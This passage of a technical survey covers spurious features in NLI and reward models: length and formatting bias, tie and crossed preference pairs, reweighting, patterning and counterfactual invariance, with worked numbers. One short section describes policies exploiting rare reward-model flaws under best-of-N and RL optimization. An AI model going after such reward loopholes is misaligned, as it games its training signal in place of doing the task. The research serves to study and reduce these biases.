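All these methods require somebody to know the shortcut in advance, and a correction for one shortcut may not help with another. He and colleagues also tested on pairs with an irrelevant phrase such as "false is not true" added, which misleads models that associate negation with contradiction. Uncorrected BERT had an F1 of 2.4 on the entailed pairs, and the version that had done well on HANS reached only 4.3. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still specified the bias in advance by using a hypothesis-only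 model. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) instead used a model trained briefly on a small sample, on the assumption that models learn shortcuts first. This avoids having to name the bias, but it also gives less weight to anything else that is easy to learn.

### Overcorrection

Clark and colleagues found a further problem when they added an artificial shortcut to MultiNLI by putting a token in front of each hypothesis. In 80% of the training examples, the token matched the correct label nine times out of ten; in the rest, it was random. A marker at the end of the hypothesis showed which group the example belonged to. The weak model received only the token at the front, so it relied on the token even in the examples where it was random.

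The main model's input included the marker, so it could learn to lower the probability of the label suggested by a random token, offsetting the weak model's misleading predictions. It still did this after the researchers removed the weak model, giving that label a probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model. When Clark and colleagues let the main model set the weak model's weight for each example, the probability rose to 34.5%.

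A correction that treats length the same way on every prompt could likewise leave a reward model biased against long answers on prompts where length was never informative. ALBM's prompt-dependent weight resembles Clark and colleagues' solution, except that ALBM keeps the length score in the final reward.

### What remains after debiasing

The tests so far use only a model's answers. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) instead trained small classifiers to detect the shortcut feature from the hidden states of debiased models. The more strongly training had pushed a model away from the shortcut, the more easily the classifiers could detect it.

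A debiased model may need to represent word overlap to avoid being misled by it, and it needs the words of a hypothesis to understand it, so encoding these features isn't necessarily a failure. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make a related argument against removing such information, and note that an earlier attempt to do so lowered accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs. Similarly, a reward model's score can ignore length in tests while its hidden state still encodes length, so later fine-tuning might bring the bias back. The NLI experiments don't show how easily that would happen.

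Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise a more basic objection to the goal of balancing the data, which they argue fails in two ways. Balancing every single word still leaves correlations between labels and combinations of words, which stronger models can exploit. And if a developer could balance everything, models could no longer learn common sense and world knowledge from the data, because these also consist of some things being more likely than others. Gururangan and colleagues had already given an example of useful knowledge in easy examples, that a dog is an animal. A model that never sees such pairs may not learn this.

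The second half of this argument matters more for reward models. Answers that cite evidence are probably better on average, even before anyone checks the evidence. A reward model trained on data where citing evidence never predicts the label would have to learn to judge quality without this useful clue. This is another reason to target padding instead of length.

### A reward model that never sees the prompt

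The hypothesis-only test has a direct counterpart for reward models. The developer deletes the prompts from the preference pairs, trains a second reward model on the responses alone, and measures how often it picks the chosen response in held-out pairs. Guessing gives 50%. (A model that sees only the prompt needs no such test, because it would give both responses the same score.)

A result well above 50% doesn't prove bias, because some responses, such as those that are garbled or break off mid-sentence, are bad whatever the question was. Poliak and colleagues likewise note that a hypothesis-only NLI model may be using real knowledge of the world. The developer therefore has to find out what the prompt-blind model relies on, for example by checking how its scores change with length or formatting.

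The baseline also misses any shortcut that depends on the prompt. A hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap with the premise. Similarly, a prompt-blind reward model can't tell whether a response agrees with the user, so passing this test gives almost no information about sycophancy.

Splitting the test pairs into easy and hard ones is also useful, but preference labels are noisier than NLI labels, and the wrong labels are concentrated in the hard set. Suppose the label names the truly better response in 80% of pairs, the prompt-blind model picks the better response in 75%, and their errors are independent. The prompt-blind model then disagrees with the label on 35% of pairs, which form the hard set, and the label is wrong in 15 of every 35 of them. A perfect reward model would score only 57% on this set, so a low score could reflect bad labels as much as a shortcut. The hard pairs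 need to be relabeled before the score is very informative.

Kaushik and colleagues edited premises, and editing prompts in a similar way could give a cleaner test of reward models. The developer keeps the same two responses but changes the prompt so that the worse response becomes the better one, for instance by replacing "Explain in detail" with "Answer in one sentence". A reward model that uses the prompt properly should get both versions right, whereas one that ignores it will prefer the same response each time and get exactly one right, whatever its biases.

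### Rare failures under optimization

NLI researchers measured accuracy on fixed test sets, so a shortcut that misled a model on 1% of examples lowered its accuracy by at most one percentage point. Optimizing against a reward model, however, can make such rare failures common.

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw, and the reward model wrongly gives all of them the top score. A random sample would barely show the problem, but best-of-N would select a flawed response 15% of the time with N = 16, 47% with N = 64 and 92% with N = 256.

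This makes the NLI results less reassuring for reward models. A gain from 62% to 69% on HANS improves a classifier, but a policy could still exploit most of the remaining errors. BERT reached 100% with HANS-like training data, yet it failed completely on passives when they were withheld from training. An NLI model with that gap loses little accuracy if passives are rare in its test set. A policy trained against a reward model with an equally narrow gap would get more reward by producing responses that fall into it, so those responses would soon become more common.

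## Adding pairs that differ only in style

Ordinary preference data rarely contain the same answer in two styles, so the labels provide little evidence of how much style alone affects preferences. Developers can create these pairs by rewriting responses. For a bias they can name, the procedure has six steps.

1. Pick one feature, such as bulleted lists, and compare how often the current reward model and people favor it.
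2. Have a language model rewrite responses to add or remove the feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Check that both versions make the same claims, and discard the pairs that fail.
4. Label the new pairs.
5. Mix them with ordinary preference pairs, so that the reward model keeps learning to judge quality.
6. Retrain the reward model, or fine-tune the existing one, and test it on kinds of rewrite that the training data lacked.

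The right label depends on which responses go into a pair.

### Four answers about a router

Suppose a user asks how to restore a router's factory settings. The correct answer is to hold down the reset button for ten seconds. A wrong answer says to unplug the router, which only restarts it. Either answer can be a paragraph or a list, and a badly biased reward model gives the four versions these scores:

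| | Paragraph | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Being correct adds 1 point and bullets add 2.

A *tie pair* contains the correct answer in both styles, with a tie label of 0.5. If d is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

tie loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The loss is at its minimum, 0.69, when the gap is 0. At the current gap of 2 it is 1.13, and the gradient pushing the scores together has size ½ tanh(d/2), or 0.38. This push weakens quickly as the gap closes. At a gap of 0.2 the loss is only 0.005 above its minimum, yet in the earlier example a bonus of that size raised the share of bulleted answers from 20% to 65% at β = 0.1. Tie pairs are therefore better at shrinking a large bonus than at eliminating a small one.

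Instead of using 0.5, a developer can flip a coin to decide which version counts as chosen. This works with the usual loss and has the same average effect, but it is noisier. For example, at a gap of 2, a label favoring the paragraph narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88, and a label favoring the list widens it with a strength of 0.12. A developer can also treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built two versions of DPO this way and could add labelled ties to translation and summarization data without lowering performance.

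An *opposed pair* combines the correct paragraph with the wrong list and labels the paragraph as chosen. The reward model currently ranks the list higher, so the loss is 1.31. Unlike a tie pair, an opposed pair carries information about quality. But if b is the bonus for bullets, the loss is −log σ(1 − b), which keeps falling as b drops below zero, so a model can do well on opposed pairs by penalizing bullets.

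*Crossed pairs* combine both styles with both answers, and the correct answer wins all four comparisons. In the two comparisons where the styles match, the bonus cancels out. The other two have a combined loss of

−log σ(1 − b) − log σ(1 + b),

which is 1.36 at b = 2 and reaches its minimum of 0.63 at b = 0. A penalty for bullets is now as costly as a bonus of the same size. The price is more rewriting, since both answers need a second version.

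*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes RM-Bench, a test set for reward models that uses crossed pairs. Each correct and each incorrect response comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons. Wang et al. trained a reward model on ordinary data, and it was right 87.6% of the time when the correct response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect response had the richer style. Copying this design for training needs some care, because a short version of a detailed answer usually contains less information.

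### What the rewriter changes by accident

All three designs assume that the rewrite changes only the style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives an example in which it doesn't. The original answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, although the instruction was to change only the length. Labeling this pair a tie would train the reward model to treat the extra information as worthless. To catch such errors, reviewers can list the claims in each version and look for any that appear in only one. Another warning sign is people consistently favoring one version when they are judging only accuracy.

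A rewriter can also leave traces of its own style in the text, such as recurring phrases or an unusually even tone. If only the rejected responses were rewritten, these traces predict the label and become a new spurious feature. The developer can check for this by having the rewriter paraphrase some responses without changing the target feature. If the scores change, the reward model is reacting to the rewriter's style.

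Finally, the rewrites may cover too few forms of the feature. A reward model trained on pairs with round bullets may still reward numbered lists or headings, much as BERT failed on the sentence templates that McCoy and colleagues withheld. The developer can check for this by leaving one form out of training and then measuring the score gap on it.

Reber and colleagues designed a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to account for unintended changes a language model makes when it rewrites a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* explains that the model rewrites a response to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove the feature. The protocol compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

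Suppose a paragraph scores 1.5, its rewrite as a bulleted list scores 1.4, and a rewrite of that list back into a paragraph scores 1.2. Comparing the original with the list suggests that bullets lower the score by 0.1. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that bullets raise it by 0.2 and that rewriting lowers it by 0.3. The second estimate is better if one round of rewriting shifts the score by about as much as two rounds do. It can still be wrong if the second round loses content, for example when the model pads the answer in the first round and then cuts more than the padding in the second.

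The second rewrite is meant to turn a structured answer back into a plain one, but the instruction for it in the appendix of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is to remove agreeable language, with no mention of structure. It matches the instruction for sycophancy almost word for word, so it may be only a copying error in the paper. If the rewriter received this instruction, many of the "plain" answers would still have contained lists.

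### When the biased answer always loses

The main experiment in that paper used opposed pairs to correct explicit reward models' bias toward length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers started with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. For each feature, they looked for training pairs in which neither response had it, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the winner. Each correction needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs, though for structure and jargon the researchers also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

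They tested the models on 100 pairs per feature, made with the double rewrite, and collected three human judgments on each pair. They counted how often the models chose the version with more of the feature and how often the models disagreed with the human majority. The table shows how much these two rates changed after fine-tuning, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Choosing the version with more of it | Disagreeing with people |
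|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The intervals may be wider than necessary because they treat the scores before and after as independent samples, although both come from the same pairs. The three human judges for vagueness were the paper's own authors, because the questions needed expertise.

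For structure and sycophancy, fine-tuning moved the models slightly further from human judgments, which the paper attributes to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. The weakness of opposed pairs is that the feature loses in every added pair, so training pushes the models away from it even when they have no excess preference for it. Measuring the human rate first would have shown that these two corrections weren't needed, at least if human preference is the standard.

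The researchers also trained models to correct three features at once, using 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The models then chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better response, dropped by about 0.9% on average after this combined training, but hardly changed when the models were trained to correct one feature at a time.

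This is a good result for so little data, but GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected response in the added training pairs, so the models could have learned to give lower scores to text that GPT-4o had rewritten. The double rewrite prevents this from affecting the test results, since both test versions come from GPT-4o, but the reward could still include that penalty. The paper also didn't train a policy against the corrected models, so it is unknown whether the correction would hold under optimization.

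### Why ties reduce the weight on bullets

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how preference training comes to rely on a spurious feature and why tie pairs help. They analyze DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant.

Let Q be how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and B how many more bullets it has, both in suitable units. While the score gaps are small, training ends at weights w_Q and w_B that satisfy

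mean(Q²) × w_Q + mean(QB) × w_B = k × mean(Q)

mean(QB) × w_Q + mean(B²) × w_B = k × mean(B),

where k is 2/β. Bullets can gain weight in two ways. One is *mean spurious bias*, when chosen responses have more bullets on average and mean(B) is above zero. The Skywork data have this property. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The other is *correlation leakage*, when differences in quality and in bullets go together, so that mean(QB) isn't zero and the two weights depend on each other.

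Suppose mean(Q²) and mean(B²) are both 1, mean(QB) is 0.5, and both right-hand sides are 0.3. Then the weights on quality and bullets are both 0.2. A model trained on quality alone would give quality a weight of 0.3, so part of that weight has shifted to bullets.

If we add tie pairs with coin-flip labels until they make up half of the data, the ties contribute only to mean(B²). The two versions in each tie are equally good, so Q is zero, and the random labels make B average out to zero. If B² averages 5 among the ties, the coefficient of w_B in the second equation rises from 1 to 6 relative to the other terms. The weight on bullets then drops from 0.2 to 0.03, and the weight on quality rises to 0.29. The ties work like a penalty on large weights that applies only to the spurious feature. The labels have to be random because if the plain version always won, mean(B) would fall and the model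 could learn a negative weight on bullets.

Moya and colleagues prove that either mean spurious bias or leakage "generically" gives the spurious feature some weight, but the exceptions are important. If the right-hand side of the second equation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, both conditions would still hold, but bullets would get no weight. This happens when raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality, and the reward model can measure quality perfectly, because bullets then provide no further information. So in practice bullets gain weight because raters like them, or because the reward model measures quality imperfectly and bullets help predict it.

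That second possibility also limits what ties can do, since somebody has to judge that two responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, pointed out that developers never observe quality itself, only better and worse proxies for it, such as a careful review and a quick one. Someone replied, agreeing that ties can't take a model beyond the best available proxy but adding that they can reduce its reliance on the worse ones. In simulations where tied responses were only nearly equal in quality, the spurious weight still shrank, provided the differences in quality were small compared with the differences in style.

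The language-model experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to choose between two hotels. A hotel's true quality depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, including the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in the training data but had no effect on it. For the tie pairs, the researchers took two hotels of nearly equal quality and gave one, chosen at random, the most impressive values in all seven fields and the other the least impressive.

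| Seven irrelevant fields in the test | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Track quality, as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Track quality in reverse | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Ties made up 70% of this training mix and did not hurt performance on data like the training set. Unexpectedly, the model trained with ties did better when the irrelevant fields predicted quality in the wrong direction than when they were unrelated to quality. A model that still relied somewhat on those fields should do worst when they predict in the wrong direction, so this model's remaining errors must have some other cause, or it uses the fields in a more complicated way than the theory allows.

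The same equations would apply to an explicit reward model with a linear layer on top of fixed features, because the Bradley–Terry loss has the same form. The paper's only experiment of that kind used a small network to score artificial numerical data. A training mix with 25% ties raised its accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the spurious features favored the wrong option.

### Choosing which ties to add

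Some ties are much more useful than others, because training on a pair changes nothing if the model already gives both versions the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a small number of ties from a fixed pool.

They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone. They then estimate each tie's *influence*, which is how much the model's reliance on spurious features would fall if that tie joined the training data with a small weight. They measure reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap. Influence is proportional to

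tanh(m/2) × alignment,

where m is the model's present score gap on the tie. Alignment is how directly the tie pushes against the model's current reliance, after the weights on the legitimate features have readjusted. It can have the wrong sign, in which case adding the tie makes the model more reliant on spurious features. For small weights, the best set of a given size consists simply of the ties with the largest influence. In simulations, the predicted influence had the right sign 99.8% of the time.

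Calculating influence requires gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. Picking the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction takes less compute, because it only requires running the model on them. If the style differences among the ties follow the same pattern as those in the ordinary data, and are normally distributed, the expected influence of a tie with score gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a gap of 0.2.

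The language-model tests again used DPO on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, with two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel task. In the other, the safer of two real responses was always preferred and usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. Deleting the emojis from a response produced a perfect tie with the original. With the spurious correlation reversed for testing, picking 500 ties by score gap instead of at random raised the model's accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on the hotel task and from 59.3% to 68.4% on the emoji task. An explicit reward model, again a small network on artificial data, did better with 500 ties chosen by score gap than with 1,500 random ones.

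High accuracy on reversed data could also mean that the model has learned the opposite bias. The researchers therefore tested on data where the spurious features carried no information, since a bias in either direction lowers accuracy there. On this test the small reward model scored 73.8% with 500 chosen ties and 71.1% with 500 random ones, so choosing the ties did reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. On data like the training set, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.7% to 82.8%, when all 2,000 ties were used.

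The edits in these experiments were exact, which avoids the hardest practical problem. When a language model does the rewriting, a large score gap between two supposedly equal versions may mean that the rewrite damaged the content, and selecting the largest gaps would then collect the rewriter's worst mistakes. If 100 of 2,000 rewrites were damaged and all of them had unusually large gaps, they would make up a fifth of the 500 ties with the largest gaps, compared with about a twentieth of 500 ties chosen at random. Ranking pairs by score gap is still useful to a developer who can't check every pair, because reviewers can read the rewrites with the largest gaps before any of them go into training.

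## Rebalancing and reweighting existing preference data

Rewriting a response can damage its content. A developer can avoid this risk by leaving responses unchanged and adjusting how much each preference pair counts in training, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

### Balancing 1,000 pairs

Suppose judges chose the longer response in 800 of 1,000 pairs. Subsampling randomly deletes 600 of those 800, leaving 200 pairs that the longer response won and 200 that the shorter one won. With matching, for each pair that the shorter response won, the developer keeps one with a similar length gap that the longer response won. Without matching, slightly longer responses might still usually win and much longer ones usually lose, and the reward model could learn that pattern even though the totals are equal.

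Reweighting keeps every preference pair and multiplies its loss by an importance weight, which is the share of the data the developer wants that pair's group to have divided by the group's actual share. Suppose the longer response is preferred in 800 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200. To give the groups equal shares, the developer weights each of the 800 pairs by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each of the other 200 by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 500. For a reward model that looks only at length, the bonus for longer responses that minimizes the loss then drops from 1.39 to zero.

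The price is precision, because training now depends heavily on 200 pairs. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted pairs would be about as informative:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

Subsampling would leave only 400.

One argument against full balancing is that equal shares are the wrong target if longer answers really are better on average. If reviewers who had checked the content preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, weights of 0.75 and 2 would reproduce that share, with an effective sample size of 800.

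### A second feature

Now suppose that every pair also contains one bulleted response and one plain one.

| | Chosen response has the bullets | Rejected response has the bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 700 | 100 |
| Chosen response is shorter | 190 | 10 |

The bulleted response won 89% of the time. The length weights correct the length bias but slightly worsen the bias toward bullets. They raise the bulleted response's weighted share of wins to 91% because they give more influence to the 190 short bulleted winners.

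To balance both features, the developer has to weight two kinds of pair separately. When one response is both longer and bulleted and the other is neither, the first wins 700 times out of 710, so its ten losses each need a weight of 35.5 and its 700 wins a weight of 0.51. When the longer response has no bullets and the shorter one does, the longer one wins 100 times out of 290, so its wins need a weight of 1.45 and its losses 0.76. These weights reduce the effective sample size to 76, and ten pairs account for more than a third of the total weight. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample size to 643, but longer, bulleted responses still win 88% of the weighted comparisons with shorter, unbulleted ones.

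Each additional feature doubles the number of cells. Ten features make 1,024 cells, more than there are pairs, and correlated features leave many of them empty. A developer can instead fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all the features and use its predictions to calculate the weights. The regression fills the empty cells by assuming that the effects of the features add up, which the developer can't check in those cells because they contain no data.

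### Length balancing in 2023

*A Long Way to Go* tested length balancing on reward models with 7 billion parameters. It grouped pairs by length gap into bins 10 tokens wide, matched pairs within each bin, and discarded the surplus. Besides WebGPT and StackExchange, it used RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote the better and worse responses under different instructions. The arrows show the change from ordinary to balanced training.

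| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen, original data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Average response after PPO, in tokens | 230 → not reported | 257 → 148 | 94 → 82 |

On StackExchange, the policy's responses became shorter than before PPO (203 tokens), and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's responses 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44% of comparisons, and its reward model still strongly favored longer responses. Reward model accuracy fell on all three datasets. Some of that loss may come from having less data, since balancing must have discarded at least 11%, 19% and 26% of the pairs. Because the imbalances were mild, weighting the pairs would have sacrificed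 less data. With one weight for each direction, the effective sample size would have been at least 93% of the original in every case.

To find out why the bias could survive balancing, the researchers trained reward models on the original data for five epochs and tracked the score gap on each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. The label usually favored the longer response in pairs where a model confidently agreed with it, and the shorter response in pairs where a model confidently disagreed. The researchers suggest that a small number of easy, length-biased pairs dominate training. The bias may also survive because balancing length leaves other features correlated with length, as in the bullet example, and the reward model can still favor long responses through them.

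They also tried re-pairing existing responses from the dataset. In each extra pair, a response that had lost its original comparison was labeled as preferred over a response to a different prompt. Adding 25% more data this way lowered the length correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any dataset. On RLCD, however, the policy's responses grew to 112 tokens, longer than under the ordinary reward model, even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43.

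### Learning weights from validation data

Balancing requires the developer to name the feature to balance. In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead learned a weight for each training example, mainly to limit the damage from wrong labels. They cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy.

Their method starts by scoring each example several times with a reward model, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. The starting weight is

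exp(u − γq),

where u is the variance of the scores and q is the distance between the label and the average score, divided by the range of the scores. The constant γ controls the penalty for disagreement. An example gets a high weight if the model is unsure about it, and a low weight if the model is sure and the label contradicts it.

The method then adjusts the weights to minimize

validation loss + λ × sum of (weight − starting weight)²,

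where the validation loss belongs to a reward model trained with those weights, and λ limits how far they can move. Retraining for every adjustment would be far too expensive, so the algorithm updates the weights and the model together, in small steps.

The resulting 12-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 50,000 examples from five datasets, scored 90.5% on RewardBench. The closest competitor, ArmoRM, scored 90.4% after training on at least ten times as much data. A policy trained with the new reward model won 61.2% of comparisons against a policy trained with a baseline reward model.

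These results concern accuracy and are not evidence of debiasing. The starting weights could make a bias worse. If a reward model confidently scores short answers low, a short answer with a high rating looks like a labeling error, so the method gives it a low weight, even though such an example would correct the model. The validation stage can raise that weight, but only if the validation data contain enough good short answers. If the same raters labeled both sets, the validation loss will probably reward the same preference for length.

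### Measuring how one pair affects a bias

Wang and colleagues use a more direct method, called patterning. They specify how a measured bias should change, estimate how each training pair affects it, and use those estimates to calculate a weight for each pair. The method uses *susceptibilities*, a physics term for how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence.

They start from a trained reward model with parameters θ*. Many nearby parameter settings θ fit the training data about as well, and patterning gives each of them a probability proportional to

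exp(−c × L(θ) − (g/2) × ‖θ − θ*‖²).

L is the average training loss, and c and g are constants. The first term favors settings that fit the data, and the second keeps them close to the trained model. The method then averages a chosen quantity, φ(θ), over all these settings. One such quantity is the loss on test pairs where the better response has the plainer style.

If one training pair gets slightly more weight, settings that fit that pair well become more probable, and the average of φ shifts. The pair's susceptibility is the rate of that shift, up to a constant factor. It equals a covariance:

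χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on that pair. For example, suppose there are only two settings, equally probable. In one, the pair's loss is 0.1 below the average training loss and φ is 1.0. In the other, it is 0.1 above the average and φ is 1.2. The covariance is 0.01, so the susceptibility is −0.01, and more weight on this pair lowers φ. The covariance makes it possible to estimate the effect of every pair from one sample of nearby models, without retraining once per pair. It is closely related to the influence estimates that Moya and colleagues used to choose ties.

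In the main experiment, the tracked quantities are the losses on RM-Bench's three groups of comparisons: Easy (the correct response has the richer style), Normal (the styles match) and Hard (the incorrect response has the richer style). The target d is (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss and lowering the other two. A preference for rich style helps on Easy comparisons, so a model that loses that preference should do worse on them.

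Each training pair then has three susceptibilities, which form its profile x. The weights are

weight = 1 + α × xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹d,

where X is the matrix of all the profiles and α sets the strength of the correction. Pairs that push the losses in the target direction get more weight, and pairs that push the other way get less. The inverse matrix corrects for the tendency of the three losses to move together. For small changes, the formula gives the smallest adjustment (in squared terms) that has the desired effect.

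Some weights are negative. For those pairs, patterning swaps the chosen and rejected responses and uses the weight's absolute value. This happened to 5.3% of the 74,508 Skywork pairs, so patterning went beyond ordinary reweighting and trained the reward model against the original labels on nearly 4,000 pairs.

### What patterning changed

Wang et al. retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with the new weights. They also tried a finer target, which tracks the three losses separately in five prompt categories, and a set of weights based only on length. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy relative to training on the unweighted data. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward model accuracy.

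| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target with 3 losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Target with 15 losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Length only (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

The three-loss target reduced the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 45.2 points to 17.0, but overall accuracy stayed about the same (66.9% before and 66.4% after). The reward model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The effect varied by subject. Easy and Hard accuracy were nearly equal on chat prompts after the change, at 65.5% and 65.9%, while Hard accuracy on code stayed near 29%.

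The length-only weights overcorrected, leaving the reward model more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. They are a weak baseline, though, because the researchers scaled them to match patterning and did not tune their strength. A gentler length correction might do much better. SteerRM, another point of comparison, suppresses formatting-related features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. Its best gains on Hard comparisons were 10.3 points, or 13.2 when it used RM-Bench samples to find the features, but these were on different reward models.

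The three-loss target seems to have corrected mainly for length, not formatting. The weights had a correlation of −0.23 with how many more words the chosen response had than the rejected one. Their correlations with lists and headings were weaker and almost vanished among pairs of similar length.

The correction also lowered accuracy on Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% in one category, harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and patterning had swapped the labels on 27% of them, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on Hard comparisons.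 The cause was easier to find because the method applies its correction to individual training pairs.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Reusing the weights on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but on Llama 3.1 8B it raised accuracy by only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6). A developer could therefore calculate weights once for a family of models, but should not expect them to work as well on other families.

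All these gains were measured on the benchmark that defined the target, and the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength. They did not train a policy against the corrected reward model.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of pair that is missing from the data. If the bullet example lacked its ten exceptions, nothing in the data would contradict the rule that a long bulleted answer beats a short plain one. The developer can spot missing kinds of pairs in the cell counts before training. If a cell is nearly empty, the loss jumps during training whenever a batch contains one of its heavily weighted pairs, and results vary widely between random seeds.

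Wrong labels are a more common problem, because they tend to be concentrated among the counterexamples. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 875 of 1,000 pairs and judges mislabel 10% of pairs regardless of length. They will choose the longer response in 800 pairs and the shorter one in 200, and about 88 of those 200 choices will be wrong. Weights of 0.625 for the first group and 2.5 for the second raise the weighted error rate from 10% to 23%. With an error rate of 20%, the same 800 to 200 split could arise even if the longer response were always better, and every counterexample would be wrong. During training, the loss on the heavily weighted pairs is likely to stay high while the loss on the others falls. If the loss on the heavily weighted pairs drops in later epochs while accuracy on carefully checked pairs gets worse, the model is probably memorizing mistakes. Reviewers should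 read the pairs with the largest weighted losses first.

A developer who wants to balance the data for agreement with the user also depends on the accuracy of a classifier. Suppose the chosen response is the more agreeable one in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the classifier gets the direction wrong in 20% of pairs of each kind. It will count 680 such pairs instead of 800. If the developer weights the pairs to balance the classifier's counts, the more agreeable response still wins 72% of the weighted comparisons. The reward model's scores may then look unrelated to the classifier's output even though the bias remains. The developer can detect this by labeling a sample by hand, or by checking during training whether the score gap between agreeable and neutral versions of the same answer is shrinking.

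Finally, weights lose much of their effect if the reward model is flexible enough to fit every training pair. Once it gives every chosen response a 99% probability of winning, the loss on each pair is about 0.01, and so is the weighted average, whatever the weights. The model may have learned to prefer longer responses and memorized the exceptions, so that it still favors length when scoring new responses. In that case, training accuracy approaches 100% whether the longer or the shorter response won, but accuracy hardly improves on new pairs where the shorter response is better. Weighted and unweighted training runs also end with similar scores on new pairs. Stopping after one epoch, as Wang and colleagues did, leaves less time for memorization.

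## Penalizing dependence on a named feature

Reweighting changes how much each label counts, but the loss still measures only agreement with the labels. A developer can also add a penalty to the loss that grows as the scores depend more on a named feature, such as length. Training then favors a length bonus only if the bonus improves the fit to the labels by more than it increases the penalty.

### What the score must not depend on

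Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement a formal definition. Let X be a text, Z the feature to ignore, and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps in cases with probability zero. For the router answer, Z is the formatting, and the paragraph and the list must get the same score.

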